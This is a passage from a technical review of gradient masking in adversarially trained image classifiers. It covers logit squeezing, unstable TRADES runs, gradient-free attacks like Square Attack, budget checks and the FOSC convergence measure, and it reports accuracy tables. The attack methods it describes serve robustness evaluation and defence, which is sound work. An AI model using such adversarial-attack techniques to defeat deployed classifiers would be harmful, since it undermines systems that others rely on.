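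Shrinking the logits alone can't have this effect, because rescaling them leaves the ratio unchanged, as it did for the steep line. Consistent with this, squeezing without noise left 0.00% accuracy under PGD on MNIST. Training with noise changed the ratio. A CIFAR-10 model trained with squeezing and noise had 92.68% clean accuracy and 48.78% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, while the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.25% and 45.84%.

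That lead didn't survive longer attacks on a sister model with more noise:

| PGD steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | 41.58% | 40.94% |

Shafahi and colleagues concede that the model is less robust to such attacks than the adversarially trained one, but emphasize its clean accuracy and short training time. They found that using up to nine restarts lowered accuracy under an attack with a different loss from 52.3% to 49.86%, but they report restarts and extra steps separately.

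On CIFAR-100, a squeezed model's accuracy fell from 37.08% under a 7-step attack to 26.00% under a 200-step attack. It stayed well ahead of the adversarially trained model, whose accuracy fell from 20.08% to 16.50%, but that model was a weak baseline because it was trained with two-step PGD.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mosbach and colleagues also combined squeezing with noise, and they kept 5.0% and 1.7% accuracy under the strongest attacks. The CIFAR-10 test used twice the budget, a much smaller network and different settings, so it doesn't directly refute the result at 8/255. Still, 40.94% is best treated as an upper limit, since a better attack would probably lower it. Label smoothing looks no safer, since its accuracy fell from 34.4% to 7.2% in the experiments of Summers and Dinneen. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) presents a training method designed to demonstrate the problem.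 It combines FGSM examples, large random noise and label smoothing, and the resulting models mask their gradients and look more robust than they are.

### Unstable runs of TRADES

The methods that Mosbach and colleagues broke fail almost every time. TRADES, which searches for the neighbour with the largest KL divergence, has a less obvious problem because it usually works. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* compared runs that differed only in random seed and found that the problem was mostly confined to certain runs. One unstable run had 28.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. That 18-point gap is far outside the normal range, compared with 4 points for Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network.

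Unstable runs were more common with a small batch, a low weight on the KL penalty, a high learning rate or many classes, so CIFAR-100 was worse than CIFAR-10. Training was mostly stable at a weight of 6, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10. Researchers still use this weight, as Teymourian and colleagues did for all their TRADES baselines. The risk is greater for anyone who tunes the weight or picks the best checkpoint by PGD accuracy on held-out images, because this favours runs whose PGD accuracy is inflated.

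The study traces the overestimation to gradient masking. The ten-step search stops finding neighbours with distant outputs, so the KL penalty no longer reflects the worst case in the ball. It is less clear why this happens in some runs and not others. Small batches and high learning rates both make weight updates noisier, which would fit Pan's account of catastrophic overfitting as weights drifting into a bad region. A low penalty weight lets the label loss on clean images dominate, and that loss does not keep the surface smooth around them.

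Some unstable runs recovered on their own later in training, an effect known as self-healing. This suggested a remedy in which the developer monitors how well the inner search has converged during training and adds Gaussian noise to the input images whenever the measure passes a threshold. The noise shifts the search's starting point, so a model would have to make the search fail from many points, not only from the image itself. Developers can also choose safer settings or retrain when PGD and AutoAttack disagree.

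Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the safety of TRADES, on which its users and the 2024 study disagree, among five contradictions in research on robustness testing. It reviews the literature and includes no new training runs that could settle the disagreement.

### Attacks that expose the problem

The most direct check is an attack that doesn't depend on gradients. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attacker. Its tests included the CLP and LSQ models that Mosbach and colleagues had released. Bandits and SignHunter, listed in the table, also use only the model's outputs.

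| Attack | CLP, MNIST | LSQ, MNIST | CLP, CIFAR-10 | LSQ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, default settings, one start | 62.4% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 27.0% |
| SPSA | 44.8% | 54.1% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% | 0.1% | 13.2% |
| Square Attack, one run | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| PGD, tuned, many restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

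One run of Square Attack came close to PGD with 10,000 restarts, but the other three attacks missed most of the model's vulnerability on MNIST. Avoiding backpropagation is not enough, because an attack such as SPSA still follows an estimate of the local slope, which ripples can also distort. Tuned PGD beat Square Attack by more than 5 points on the CIFAR-10 LSQ model, so it is worth running both kinds of attack, as AutoAttack does.

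Restarts and extra steps need no new code, but they take a lot of computation. Mosbach and colleagues found that, for some images, only a few of 10,000 starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake. Sometimes restarts aren't enough. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model against ℓ∞ attacks, and under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 it kept 36.0% accuracy after PGD with 100 restarts, but 2.4% after one run of Square Attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still warns that robustness scores are particularly sensitive to how researchers configure the attack.

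A third check raises the budget until the attacker can change the image into anything. If accuracy doesn't then fall to zero, the attack is broken. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports failures of this kind on classifiers for ballot images. On one network, the effect of APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, didn't grow steadily with the budget. Two others gave gradients of exactly zero because they were so confident that their outputs rounded to exactly 1 and 0 in floating-point arithmetic. A modified attack loss solved that problem.

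Passing this check is weak evidence that a model's gradients are reliable, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can leave the region where they are misleading. The squeezed CIFAR-10 model of Shafahi and colleagues passed, with accuracy falling to 0.00% at an unlimited budget, but it still lost nearly 9 points when PGD took 1,000 steps instead of 20.

Finally, one can measure whether the attack has converged. The first-order stationarity condition, or FOSC, uses the gradient $g'$ of the attacked loss at the final perturbation δ:

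$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g'\|_1 - \delta^\top g'.$$

FOSC is the most the loss could still rise inside the ball if it were linear from the current point on. When it is zero, the attacker can gain nothing more by following the gradient. In the two-pixel example from the first section, FGSM stops at (1, 1), where the gradient is (−2, −2) and FOSC is 4 + 4 = 8. At the true worst corner, (1, −1), the gradient is (4, −2) and FOSC is 6 − 6 = 0.

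FOSC needs only one extra gradient, so monitoring it during training takes little compute. On the rippled line it gives a clear warning, about 2.35, for the PGD run that bounced between two points. But an attack with much smaller steps would settle on the first crest, at δ = 0.002, where it has lowered the margin by only 0.19. The gradient there is zero, and so is FOSC. FOSC can therefore detect an attack that hasn't converged, but not one that has converged to a poor local maximum. Talluri uses it to screen models before running expensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged masked their gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen missed.
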